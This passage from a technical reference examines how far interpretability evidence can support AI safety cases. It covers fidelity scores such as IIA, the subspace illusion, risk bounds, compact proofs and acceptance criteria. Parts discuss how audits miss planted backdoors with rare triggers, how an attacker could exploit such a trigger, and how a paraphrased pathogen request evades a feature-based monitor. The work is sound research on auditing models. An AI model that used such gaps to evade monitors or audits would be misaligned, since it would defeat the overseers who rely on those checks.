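- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give each variable its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
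- The network solves the task.

The proof goes through the network one layer at a time. Each layer still holds all the information about the input, so some function of its activations can compute the value of any variable in the algorithm. The map puts that value in its own coordinate and everything else in the spare coordinates. When the researcher swaps the value in that coordinate, the map has to turn the result back into activations. Those activations only have to lead to the output that the algorithm predicts, and by assumption such activations exist. They can be unlike any that the network normally produces. The map is in effect a lookup table containing the right response to every swap, so the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

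A perfect map could exist and still be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear maps built from small reversible neural networks. They first used the task on which Geiger and colleagues had tested DAS, in which a network judges whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. With the most complex map, IIA was over 80% in a network with random weights, where guessing would score about 50%. In a trained network, rotations gave much lower scores at the third layer than at earlier ones, which seems to show where the network stores the relevant variables. With the non-linear map, IIA was nearly perfect at every layer, so the scores no longer gave evidence of where the variables were stored.

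They also tested the Mary and John task on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's only variable recorded the order of the names. IIA was close to 100% in untrained models of every size, even though an untrained model cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover these models, because it assumes that the network solves the task. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% throughout training. Scores for rotations followed the model's performance much more closely.

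In practice, flexible maps sometimes fail to fit an algorithm to a network. One candidate algorithm for the equality task copies the first object, and its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) stayed around 50% with every kind of map. The non-linear map fit this algorithm only when the researchers cut the training set from 1.28 million examples to 1,000, and then only on those 1,000 examples.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who allows only rotations may miss variables that the network stores in a more complicated form, but one who allows any map can get a perfect score that means nothing. Nobody has a principled way to decide how complex a map to allow.

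### Simple maps, new inputs and untrained networks

The obvious reply is to allow only simple maps, and the best evidence for doing so comes from networks whose algorithm the researchers had chosen. Suppose A, B and C are three true-or-false checks on the input. The formulas "(A and B) or (B and C)" and "B and (A or C)" always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the first formula and another to use the second, then tested each network for both.

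| Formula the network was trained to use | Rotation, right formula | Rotation, wrong formula | Non-linear map, either formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A and B) or (B and C) | About 100% | About 75% | Nearly 100% |
| B and (A or C) | About 100% | About 65% | About 100% |

The rotations distinguished the right formula from the wrong one in both networks, but the non-linear maps did not. This is a good reason to prefer rotations, but they only help if the network stores the variable in a form that a rotation can isolate. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks do not, including recurrent networks that store sequences in non-linear representations. Restricting the map to rotations therefore lowers the risk of falsely claiming that a network contains a variable, but raises the risk of falsely claiming that it doesn't.

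A second defence is to test the map on inputs that differ from its training inputs, and how they differ matters. In the main Pythia experiments, no sentence appeared in both the training and the test data, but the same names did. When the researchers used separate sets of names, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model, while the non-linear map still scored 100% on the trained model. The map for the untrained model had apparently depended on particular names, so an auditor who tested only new sentences would have missed the problem.

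However, a map can generalise well to new inputs and still describe an algorithm that the network does not use. In the experiment with the two formulas, the test inputs were freshly drawn random numbers, and the wrong formula still scored nearly perfectly with the non-linear maps.

Auditors can also compare the score with that of an untrained network, as in the dead salmon test. This would have shown that the perfect scores on Pythia were not evidence of a learned mechanism, because the untrained models scored just as high. But a trained network can outscore an untrained one even when the proposed mechanism is wrong. On the task with the two formulas, untrained networks often scored above 80% with non-linear maps, and trained networks scored nearly 100% for both formulas, so the wrong formula would probably have passed the comparison too.

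### Counting the explanations of one small network

Nobody can count the explanations that fit a language model perfectly, so Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

The researchers ran every possible circuit on its own, with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then tried to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. Each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000. They also started from only two algorithms and searched for parts of the network that could implement them. This search found 159 alignments with an IIA of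 100%, including some for each algorithm.

When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. They left out networks for which they found none. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

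These counts probably exaggerate the problem for larger models. Two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection. "Exclusive or" also has only four combinations of inputs, so an explanation has little behaviour to match. When the researchers trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A language model does far more, which may narrow the possibilities further. The test for circuits also measured only faithfulness, and some of the 85 circuits would presumably fail a test of completeness.

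But there is no evidence that the problem goes away in larger models. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the full network has at least 3,209. They also found that choosing the simplest explanation does not narrow the candidates to one, and they doubt that an auditor should reject a completely different explanation because it has one more component.

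### The subspace illusion

Even a plain rotation can find a direction that controls the output but plays no part in how the network normally works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that outputs whatever number it receives. It has three hidden units:

- Unit 1 copies the input, but the output ignores it.
- Unit 2 is always 0, but the output adds twice its value.
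- Unit 3 copies the input, and the output adds its value.

If the input is 1, the units hold (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. If the input is 5, they hold (5, 0, 5) and the output is 5. Suppose a researcher patches from the second run into the first, but only along the diagonal direction halfway between the axes of units 1 and 2. The two runs differ by 4 on unit 1 and by 0 on unit 2. The part of this difference that lies along the diagonal is 2 on each, so the patched units hold (3, 2, 1). The output is now

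$$2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$$

This is exactly what would happen if the diagonal carried the input. But the network passes its input through unit 3, which the patch did not touch. If the researcher replaces units 1 and 2 completely, the three units hold (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1. The diagonal works only because it combines a unit that varies but has no effect, which Makelov and colleagues call disconnected, with a unit that has an effect but never varies, which they call dormant.

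They found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. They used DAS to look for a direction that records the order of the names in the Mary and John task. They looked first in an MLP block that Wang and colleagues had not found to matter, and then in the residual stream at the same depth. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100%, the model has no preference on average, and above 100% it prefers the wrong name.

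| What they patched | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The complete activation | −8% | 124% |
| The direction that DAS found | 47% | 141% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

In the MLP block, the direction had a large effect even though patching the whole block slightly increased the preference for the right name. Most of the effect vanished when the researchers removed the part of the direction that later layers cannot read. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects, which is good evidence that the model really uses that direction. (For the residual stream, "disconnected" means that the three name-copying heads cannot use that part to decide where to attend.)

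Makelov and colleagues tested these directions on new names, objects and sentence templates, and these held-out inputs did not reveal the illusion. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP block's weights with random numbers.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who had run the Alpaca study, published a reply in 2024. According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu's group argued that the illusion may come from particular ways of evaluating a subspace, and that it depends on what one means by "cause". Méloux and colleagues report a more practical argument, that researchers can still use an explanation found with DAS to predict and control the model.

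The tiny network supports part of this reply. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in their example are artificial, because the right rotation of the hidden units turns the "illusory" diagonal into the direction that carries the input. They argue that this is less of a problem in a real model, where such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP block and the residual stream.

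A method that controls the current network may also stop working after further training. Suppose this training reduces the weight from the input to unit 1 to zero. The network still outputs its input, because the output never depended on unit 1. Patching unit 3 still works, but patching along the diagonal now does nothing. A developer who relied on the diagonal to steer the network would have lost control of it, and could not tell this from its ordinary behaviour.

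### States a network never reaches on its own

The patched state (3, 2, 1) never occurs in the tiny network's normal operation, because unit 2 is always 0 and units 1 and 3 are always equal. Researchers have recently started to ask how often interventions on language models have this problem. Grant and colleagues showed in 2026 that interventions can push a network into states outside its normal range and activate hidden pathways, according to Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*

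One symptom of this is that patching along a direction learned by DAS often changes the output more than replacing the whole state does. Replacing the whole state requires no training, so its effect must come from the network. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the two in six language models with up to about a billion parameters, for 18,221 combinations of model, task and site. The learned direction had a significantly larger effect in 90% of them. At one verb in a film review, for example, replacing the whole state had 9% of the effect of replacing the entire input, while patching along the learned direction had 86%.

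A little geometry explains how a part can outdo the whole. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the states in the two runs, and let $w$ describe how strongly the output responds to each coordinate. For small changes, the effects of replacing the whole state and of patching along a direction $d$ of length 1 are

$$\text{whole} = w \cdot \Delta \qquad\qquad \text{part} = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

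Suppose $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. Replacing the whole state changes the output by 1. Replacing only the component along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ changes it by 1.21, and replacing only the component at right angles to that direction changes it by −0.21. The two effects add up to the whole effect, so one can exceed the whole only if the other has the opposite sign. If $w$ is $(0, 1)$ instead, we get a two-dimensional example of the subspace illusion, in which replacing the whole state does nothing but replacing only the component along the halfway direction still changes the output by 0.5.

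DAS tends to find such directions because its usual training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on the last state before the output, where replacing the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. In fourteen models, directions trained with the usual objective typically had between 1.6 and 3 times that effect, depending on the model. When they instead trained the directions to match the effect of replacing the input, the directions typically came within 3% of it. The excess therefore came mostly from the training objective, not from the network. It also persisted on new prompts, in 223 of the 224 cases on one benchmark of factual knowledge where any direction could have a larger effect than the whole state.

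In the middle of the network, more than half of the excess disappeared when the researchers stopped later attention heads from changing where they attend. Many of the learned directions apparently made later heads attend to a site that would otherwise have received little attention.

At 4,300 sites, intervening on a learned direction changed the output even though replacing the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or in combination with one other site. The median effect of the learned direction was only 4% of the effect of replacing the input, but about a tenth of the effects were above 43%. An auditor who searches many sites and reports the strongest effect could easily pick one of these larger ones.

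Replacing the whole state is an imperfect standard because it can also create unusual combinations of replaced and original states. In one Pythia model, replacing the complete states at two words changed the answer about 20% more than replacing the entire input did, since the rest of the sentence kept its original states.

A pathway that activates only when a model is in an artificial state is poor evidence about how the model normally behaves, but it can still matter for safety. If the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can put the model into that state. If users can reach the model only through prompts, the auditor would need to know whether any prompt produces that state.

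### Validation and identification

*Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) argues that "validation is not identification". A score validates an explanation by measuring what happened after an intervention. To identify the mechanism, researchers also need assumptions that explain why the result points to one mechanism and not another, and raising the score from 90% to 99% does not test any of these assumptions. With activation patching, they must assume that the patch did not activate a dormant pathway. With DAS, they must assume that the search found a real alignment and not an artefact of its own training. When they ablate a concept to see whether the model uses it, they must assume that the ablation removed every trace of the concept.

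Lin and Liu audited ten well-known interpretability papers to find out whether researchers state such assumptions. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. In eight, a validation score fully or partly replaced such assumptions. The other two, including the paper on the subspace illusion, critiqued validation methods. But Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and only one person classified them.

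In a second audit, two coders reviewed 30 papers, and again neither found a section on identification assumptions. Between 19 and 26 papers used a score in place of assumptions, depending on how the coders' disagreements were settled. The coders read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, which weakens this evidence, because an abstract would not normally show whether the paper has a section on assumptions.

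The coders also often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 for whether it used a score in their place. When a second coder later recoded the 30 papers, kappa against the settled labels was only 0.08 for the first question and 0.25 for the second. Lin and Liu take the low agreement on disclosure as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but unclear coding rules could have had the same effect. The audits suggest that papers rarely state their assumptions explicitly, but they don't reliably show how often researchers draw unjustified conclusions.

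Joshi and colleagues offer a more precise way to compare a claim with its evidence, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-level causal hierarchy. The table applies this hierarchy to refusal.

| Level | Question | What a positive answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict whether the model refuses? | Whether they affect refusal at all |
| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | Whether other mechanisms do the same job, and whether the effect holds for new attacks |
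| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, would changing them have made it refuse? | Whether the same change would work on other prompts |

Evidence from one level does not justify a claim at a higher level. A probe gives evidence of association, while IIA and circuit faithfulness give evidence about the effects of interventions, averaged over many prompts. An average cannot establish a counterfactual claim about a single case, such as "this component caused the model to comply with this request."

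Joshi and colleagues think counterfactual claims about neural networks remain largely unverifiable without further assumptions, because an auditor who changes an activation has to specify what stays fixed. The auditor can at least run the same prompt again, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice. But whether a model needs a particular head to comply with a request can still depend on how the auditor handles backup heads. If the auditor removes the head and a backup takes over, the model still complies. If the auditor also holds the backup at its original value, the model may refuse.

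Having the right level of evidence is also not enough to identify a mechanism. Interventions support all 159 perfect alignments in the "exclusive or" network, but these alignments cannot all describe how the network works.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence for them. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely and others use causally. Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings. But in a safety case, a loose verb could mislead a reviewer who takes it literally.

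### When several explanations are good enough

There may be more than one correct explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Explanations can also be true at different levels of detail. In the word-entailment task that Geiger and colleagues studied, for example, it is true both that the language model compares the two words and that it first stores them separately.

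This does not explain away the results on "exclusive or", because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations of the same behaviour at the same level of detail. Many of these explanations contradict one another about what a particular unit computes. But a developer may not need to know which of them is right to make a safety argument. If two accounts of refusal make the same predictions for every request a model will receive, a developer who only wants to predict refusals can use either.

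Neel Nanda and others put forward a version of this view in 2025, arguing that researchers should judge interpretability methods by how well they perform on carefully chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed there and fail in deployment. Their example is probes built on sparse autoencoder features, which failed when the data changed. This is a good objection to relying on a single test, but it does not show that an auditor always needs to identify a unique mechanism. Joshi and colleagues themselves suggest that different uses need different amounts of identification. A classifier can work with many equivalent versions of a representation, whereas a developer who wants to edit one piece of knowledge has to separate it from the others.

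The same reasoning applies to claims in a safety case. An auditor can conclude that the network's output depends on both inputs without knowing which of the 85 perfect circuits is the real one, because this is true of all of them. But a claim that a particular hidden unit plays no part may be true of one circuit and false of another. A claim is safe to rely on if it holds under every explanation that fits the evidence equally well. An auditor can check this for a network with six hidden units by listing all the explanations, but for a language model the auditor can only check the ones somebody has thought of. A claim that a dangerous mechanism is absent could be false under an explanation that nobody has thought of.

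## How much fidelity a risk claim requires

The claim in a safety case is about the chance of harm, while a fidelity score measures how often an explanation correctly predicts a model's behaviour. Published work on interpretability rarely connects the two, so the derivations in this section are this reference's own unless attributed to a named source. The numbers in the examples are illustrative.

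### From a fidelity score to a bound on harm

Suppose a developer argues that a model is safe because one identified mechanism makes it refuse dangerous requests. The explanation is load-bearing, since the argument has nothing else to rest on. If the model behaves safely on every input where the explanation holds, it can cause harm only where the explanation fails, so

$$P(\text{harm}) \leq P(\text{explanation fails}) = 1 - F$$

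Here $F$ is the share of inputs in actual use on which the explanation holds. If $F$ is 0.95, the chance of harm is at most 5% per request. A model that answers a million requests a day could give 50,000 harmful answers a day without contradicting the developer's argument.

The true risk is probably far lower than this ceiling, because a model can depart from the explanation and still refuse. If only one such departure in 1,000 caused harm, the risk would be 0.005%. But the developer would need separate evidence for the one-in-1,000 figure, because the explanation is wrong about the inputs where the model departs from it.

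Reported scores are also not quite $F$, partly because even a useless site can score above zero. If a useless site would score 40%, an explanation that fails on 8.3% of tests would still get a raw score of 95%, since only 60% of those failures would lower the score. The ceiling then rises from 5% to 8.3%. The scores also come from runs in which a researcher has changed the model's internals, so the developer has to argue separately that the explanation holds in ordinary runs. Even a faithful explanation need not imply safety, since an accurate account of refusal might correctly predict that the model complies with dangerous requests written in code.

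To get the ceiling down to 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 tests without a single failure, on inputs that come from the conditions in which people will use the model. If the true failure rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ tests would be

$$(1 - 0.0001)^n$$

which falls to 5% when $n$ is about 30,000. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 tests.

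Testing cannot practically verify much lower ceilings. In the illustration from Buhl and colleagues, the limit was a yearly chance of one in ten million for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. If any of a million daily requests could cause such an event, the chance per request would have to be below about $3 \times 10^{-16}$, which would take about $10^{16}$ tests to show. Engineers who build critical software have the same problem. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* warns that reliability requirements can exceed what anyone can demonstrate.

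### Inputs that nobody has tested

The developer who ran 30,000 tests of the explanation could have read the model's answers instead. If none of 30,000 representative answers is harmful, the ceiling is again 1 in 10,000, and the developer doesn't have to assume that the explanation implies safety. Mechanistic evidence therefore adds nothing to the bound for inputs like those tested, and helps only if it supports a conclusion about inputs unlike them.

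*Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives an example of how this could work. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each holds on one input in a million, and the model's structure makes them independent. The chance of catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$. Researchers could estimate it from about 3 million samples by measuring each condition separately, but would need about $10^{18}$ samples to observe the catastrophe itself.

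This saving depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. If one unusual kind of prompt tends to satisfy all three at once, the chance of them occurring together could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times greater than if they were independent. The researchers would have to show from the model's structure that nothing links the conditions.

ARC calls an estimate deductive if it follows from the network's structure, and inductive if it assumes that unchecked inputs resemble the checked ones. By this standard, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is inductive even though it concerns the model's internals, because it is an average over a sample. To extrapolate from IIA, a developer needs a further reason to expect the model to use the same mechanism on new inputs.

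The best reason to expect an explanation to hold on new inputs would be a demonstration, from the weights, that every route to the dangerous output passes through the mechanism. Nobody can yet demonstrate this for a large language model. A more realistic reason is a record of correct predictions about inputs unlike those the explanation came from, such as the errors that Wang and colleagues provoked by adding a sentence to the Mary and John prompts. The developer could also check whether the mechanism is operating on each new input as it arrives.

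Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried such a check on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They first located a mechanism on ordinary prompts. For each new prompt, they transplanted the relevant internal value into runs on several familiar prompts and checked whether the outputs changed as the algorithm predicted. If the outputs did, the model had probably computed the value properly, and its answer to the new prompt was probably right.

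The check's score is how often it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5. When the language of the Mary and John prompts was changed, the check scored 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the model's own confidence and 0.607 for a probe on the last token of the prompt. The check scored highest on eight of ten such changes, which included typos, distracting text and new wording.

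This is good evidence that causal explanations can extrapolate, although the check predicted whether answers were correct, not whether they were harmful, and the researchers chose the prompt changes themselves. The results give weaker support for relying on fidelity scores. Features with a higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but Huang and colleagues found that this relationship disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some features in early layers had a high IIA but predicted correctness poorly on the changed prompts, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly. Raising a score from 0.95 to 0.99 may therefore do little to justify extrapolation.

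### Rare triggers

An explanation can omit a mechanism entirely and still get a nearly perfect score if the mechanism is rarely active. Suppose it is active on one input in 100,000. Each interchange intervention uses two inputs, so the chance that the mechanism is active on at least one of them is about 2 in 100,000. Even if all of those swaps fail, as long as the others succeed,

$$\text{IIA} \approx 1 - 2 \times 10^{-5} = 0.99998$$

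An auditor who tests 740 random pairs, enough for a margin of ±0.05, has about a 1.5% chance of including the trigger. A 95% chance would require about 150,000 pairs, and the auditor would then probably dismiss a single failure as noise. A model that receives a million requests a day would receive the trigger about ten times daily.

The situation is worse if somebody knows the trigger. Suppose that no input is more than $k$ times as common in use as it was in testing. Then

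$$P_{\text{use}}(\text{explanation fails}) \leq k \times P_{\text{test}}(\text{explanation fails})$$

If no input is more than 10 times as common in use as in testing, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 in testing guarantees at most 1 in 1,000 in use. But an attacker who always sends a trigger that made up 1 in 100,000 test inputs makes it 100,000 times as common. Even if the failure rate in testing was only $10^{-5}$, the bound on the failure rate in use is then $100{,}000 \times 10^{-5} = 1$, which guarantees nothing. An average score, however high, cannot support a claim about rare or adversarial inputs.

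Testing the model's behaviour on random samples has the same weakness. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that if an output's probability is far below $1/n$, then $n$ samples will almost always miss it, so they can't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies harmful outputs with probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$, which can become almost certain to occur when a model is widely used.

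The method in the 2026 paper breaks a rare event into stages. If one input in ten reaches the first level of some score, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on for seven levels, the event has a probability of $10^{-7}$, but no single stage is hard to sample. This works if the score rises gradually as inputs get closer to producing the output. It would probably work badly for a planted backdoor that responds only to an exact phrase, because nearly correct phrases might not raise the score.

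### What a clean audit adds

Evidence from a model's internals is easier to use when it only has to corroborate other evidence. Suppose a reviewer already estimates from other evidence a 5% chance that the model has a dangerous flaw. An audit detects the flaw 80% of the time and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound models.

Out of 1,000 models in this position, 50 have the flaw and 950 don't. The audit misses 10 of the flawed models and clears 855 of the sound ones, so after a clean result

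$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.20}{0.05 \times 0.20 + 0.95 \times 0.90} = \frac{10}{865} \approx 1.2\%$$

The audit has cut the probability by a factor of about four, but this depends heavily on its sensitivity. Three detections out of three support a lower bound of only 37% for that sensitivity. At 37%, the audit misses 31.5 of the 50 flawed models, and a clean result lowers the probability only to 3.6%.

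| Sensitivity of the audit | Chance of a flaw after a clean result | Chance of a flaw after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 3.6% | 16% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 30% |
| 95% | 0.3% | 33% |
| 99% | 0.06% | 34% |

Bertolino and Strigini make the same point about ordinary software in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*. How much we should trust a program that passes its tests depends on how likely those tests were to expose any faults it had.

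Causal fidelity affects this calculation through the audit's sensitivity. Suppose a tool catches 95% of the flaws that work through mechanisms its explanation covers, and none of the others. If the explanation covers the mechanisms behind 85% of flaws, the audit's sensitivity is 81%, but if it covers those behind only 40%, the sensitivity is 38%. An auditor can't infer the share of possible flaws covered from a faithfulness score measured on the model's usual behavior.

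The reviewer's starting estimate also matters. A reviewer who starts at 20% will be at 5.3% after a clean audit with 80% sensitivity, which is above where the first reviewer began. A second clean audit would take the first reviewer from 1.2% to about 0.3%, but only if the two audits' errors are independent. If both audits miss the same flaws, the second clean result shouldn't lower the estimate any further.

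These are probabilities that the model has the flaw, not that it causes harm, so the developer can multiply them by the chance that a flawed model gets past the other safeguards, which makes even a modest audit quite useful. For the audit alone to lower the probability from 5% to 1 in 10,000, its sensitivity would have to be about 99.8%, and showing this would take about 1,750 consecutive detections.

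### Compact proofs

Sampling can always miss something, so a stricter approach is to prove a bound that covers every input. If the network is small enough, a researcher can do this by running it on every possible input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding the network's mechanism could make the proof shorter, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

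They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy. Running one model on all of the roughly 17 million possible inputs takes about 140 trillion operations.

The models' attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next one down, and copies what it attends to. Gross and colleagues proved that such a model gets a sequence right whenever it gets right all the related sequences with at most three different numbers. They also found that the order of the numbers barely affects the model's output, so they could assume the worst order each time without weakening the result much. Checking the remaining cases takes about 34 million operations, roughly four million times fewer than checking every sequence.

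| Proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Best of the still shorter proofs | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same proof with a cruder way of adding up errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

Some of the other short proofs gave bounds close to zero.

Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a "pessimal ablation", because it must hold even if the unexplained parts of the model take whatever values do the most damage. The auditor therefore can't choose convenient replacement values, a choice that made a large difference to the score of the Mary and John circuit.

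The bounds are loose because a researcher who can't explain why small errors don't all push the output in the same direction has to allow for the possibility that they do. Suppose an explanation leaves 100 errors, each of which could shift the output by 0.01 in either direction. If their signs are random and independent, the total will typically be about 0.1, but the researcher has to allow for a total of 1. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately before multiplying them, the real error in the product was small, but the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger, and the bound became trivial. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate.

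For a risk claim, the error rate matters more than the accuracy. The proof that accuracy is at least 95.3% allows an error rate of up to 4.7%, about 60 times the true rate of 0.08%. A failure triggered by one input in 100,000 could easily fall within that bound, so the proof does not rule out rare failures even though it covers every input. To rule one out, a developer would need an error bound below the failure rate in question, or a proof that no input produces the harmful output.

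Proofs can still help researchers choose between explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied small networks that combine two reorderings of five objects into one. Earlier researchers had published two conflicting accounts of how such networks work, and neither yielded a useful bound on accuracy. A new explanation led to a proof that ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The checking program does not assume that the explanation is correct, so a wrong explanation can produce a weak bound but not a false one, a protection that no fidelity score offers.

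### Scaling beyond toy models

The networks in these two studies were tiny. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) extended the method to an MLP layer in a model that adds two numbers and takes the remainder after dividing by 59. They showed that the layer approximates an integral by adding up rectangles, one for each neuron. This let them bound its relative error without running every input, but the bounds were 0.48 to 0.70, while the true errors were 0.03 to 0.05.

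Researchers also had to write each of these proofs by hand for a particular task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to generate them from a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features to reconstruct many layers. The main tests used a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The method gave meaningful bounds only within single MLP layers, partly because the proof has to treat interactions between features as error. The paper describes the procedure as "not yet practically applicable to large models".

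Other researchers prove guarantees only for a small region of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* joins a circuit and its full network into one larger network, then uses verification software to bound the difference between their outputs for every input in the region. It applies this method to image classifiers commonly used in verification research. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies statements about attention, such as which tokens receive the most, over a bounded set of changes to an input.

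Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply verification to the autoencoders and similar networks that researchers use to read features from language models. In their opening example, a request about cultivating a pathogen activates features for pathogens, but a paraphrase activates features for workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on those features would let the paraphrase through. For one GPT-2 autoencoder, special training cut the certified reconstruction error by about 90%. Even then, they could guarantee that only two or three of the 20 most active features would stay among the top 20 when the wording changed. Part of the reason may be GPT-2, which changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the mildest paraphrases. The verification software also can't yet follow a set of inputs through a whole language model, so they certified each layer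 separately.

Gross and colleagues suggested giving up worst-case guarantees in favour of estimates that assume unexplained errors behave typically, an idea ARC is pursuing. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates a network's average output from its weights, without running it. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best methods sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. They could also sometimes estimate probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could measure, with an error below 30%. An estimate like this could reveal a rare trigger that no test input contains. But all of these networks had random weights, and the method relies on that.

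Training makes the problem much harder. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of small trained networks, including some that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The researchers worked out the error rate of a 10-parameter network, about 1 in 13,000, with a handful of calculations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. The largest network they believe they more or less understand has 32 parameters. They studied another with 432 parameters at length and found several neurons that track the largest numbers so far, but most of the rest were too densely connected to explain. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate that network's accuracy from its structure as efficiently as by sampling.

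## Proposed acceptance criteria compared

Researchers who measure causal fidelity need a threshold for calling a result a success. The table lists thresholds from the studies described so far.

| Score | Level treated as success | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) | 1 | The definition of exact abstraction |
| IIA | 0.98 | Room for minor noise, and an easier search |
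| IIA | 0.85 | The model's own accuracy on the task |
| IIA | 0.8, 0.9 or 0.95 | None |
| Circuit faithfulness | At least the full model's margin | Removing the other heads does no harm on balance |
| Circuit faithfulness | 95% of loss recovered | Intuition |
| Recovery after restoring heads | 0.90 or 0.95 | None |
| Completeness | A small difference for every subset, with no number | The definition |

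None of these levels reflects the harm that a wrong claim could do, so a safety reviewer can't adopt one as is. Six proposals from 2026 offer other criteria, and only one is based on a numerical threshold. According to two other views, fidelity thresholds may not be worth seeking at all.

### A threshold with a certified lower bound

Under this rule, the auditor decides in advance which inputs and interventions to sample, how to score them and what threshold to meet. The claim passes if the lower end of the confidence interval reaches the threshold. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* provides intervals that stay valid however often the auditor checks them. Under its reporting checklist, auditors who scan many candidates must correct for this or label their intervals as optimistic.

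The interval is valid whatever threshold the auditor chooses, but the auditor should preregister the threshold. Otherwise, an auditor who sees a lower bound of 0.88 can set the threshold at 0.85 and guarantee a pass. The auditor should also preregister the type of interval, because the choice can change the conclusion. When Asiaee compared two simplified networks on the same tests, their fidelity differed by about three percentage points. The simplest interval for that difference had a margin of ±6.7 points and included zero, while the betting interval had a margin of ±1.6 points and excluded it.

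Scores just above the threshold take the most tests to certify. For an explanation with a fidelity of about 0.92, certifying 0.90 took a median of 1,217 tests over five runs, compared with 64 for an explanation at 0.99. Two methods that concentrated on likely failures needed more tests for the 0.92 explanation, with medians of 1,708 and 3,800.

The best argument for this rule is that it leaves little to the reviewer's discretion. Unlike the other proposals, it requires two reviewers with the same plan and data to reach the same verdict, and it prevents the auditor from improving the result by stopping when the data happen to look favorable.

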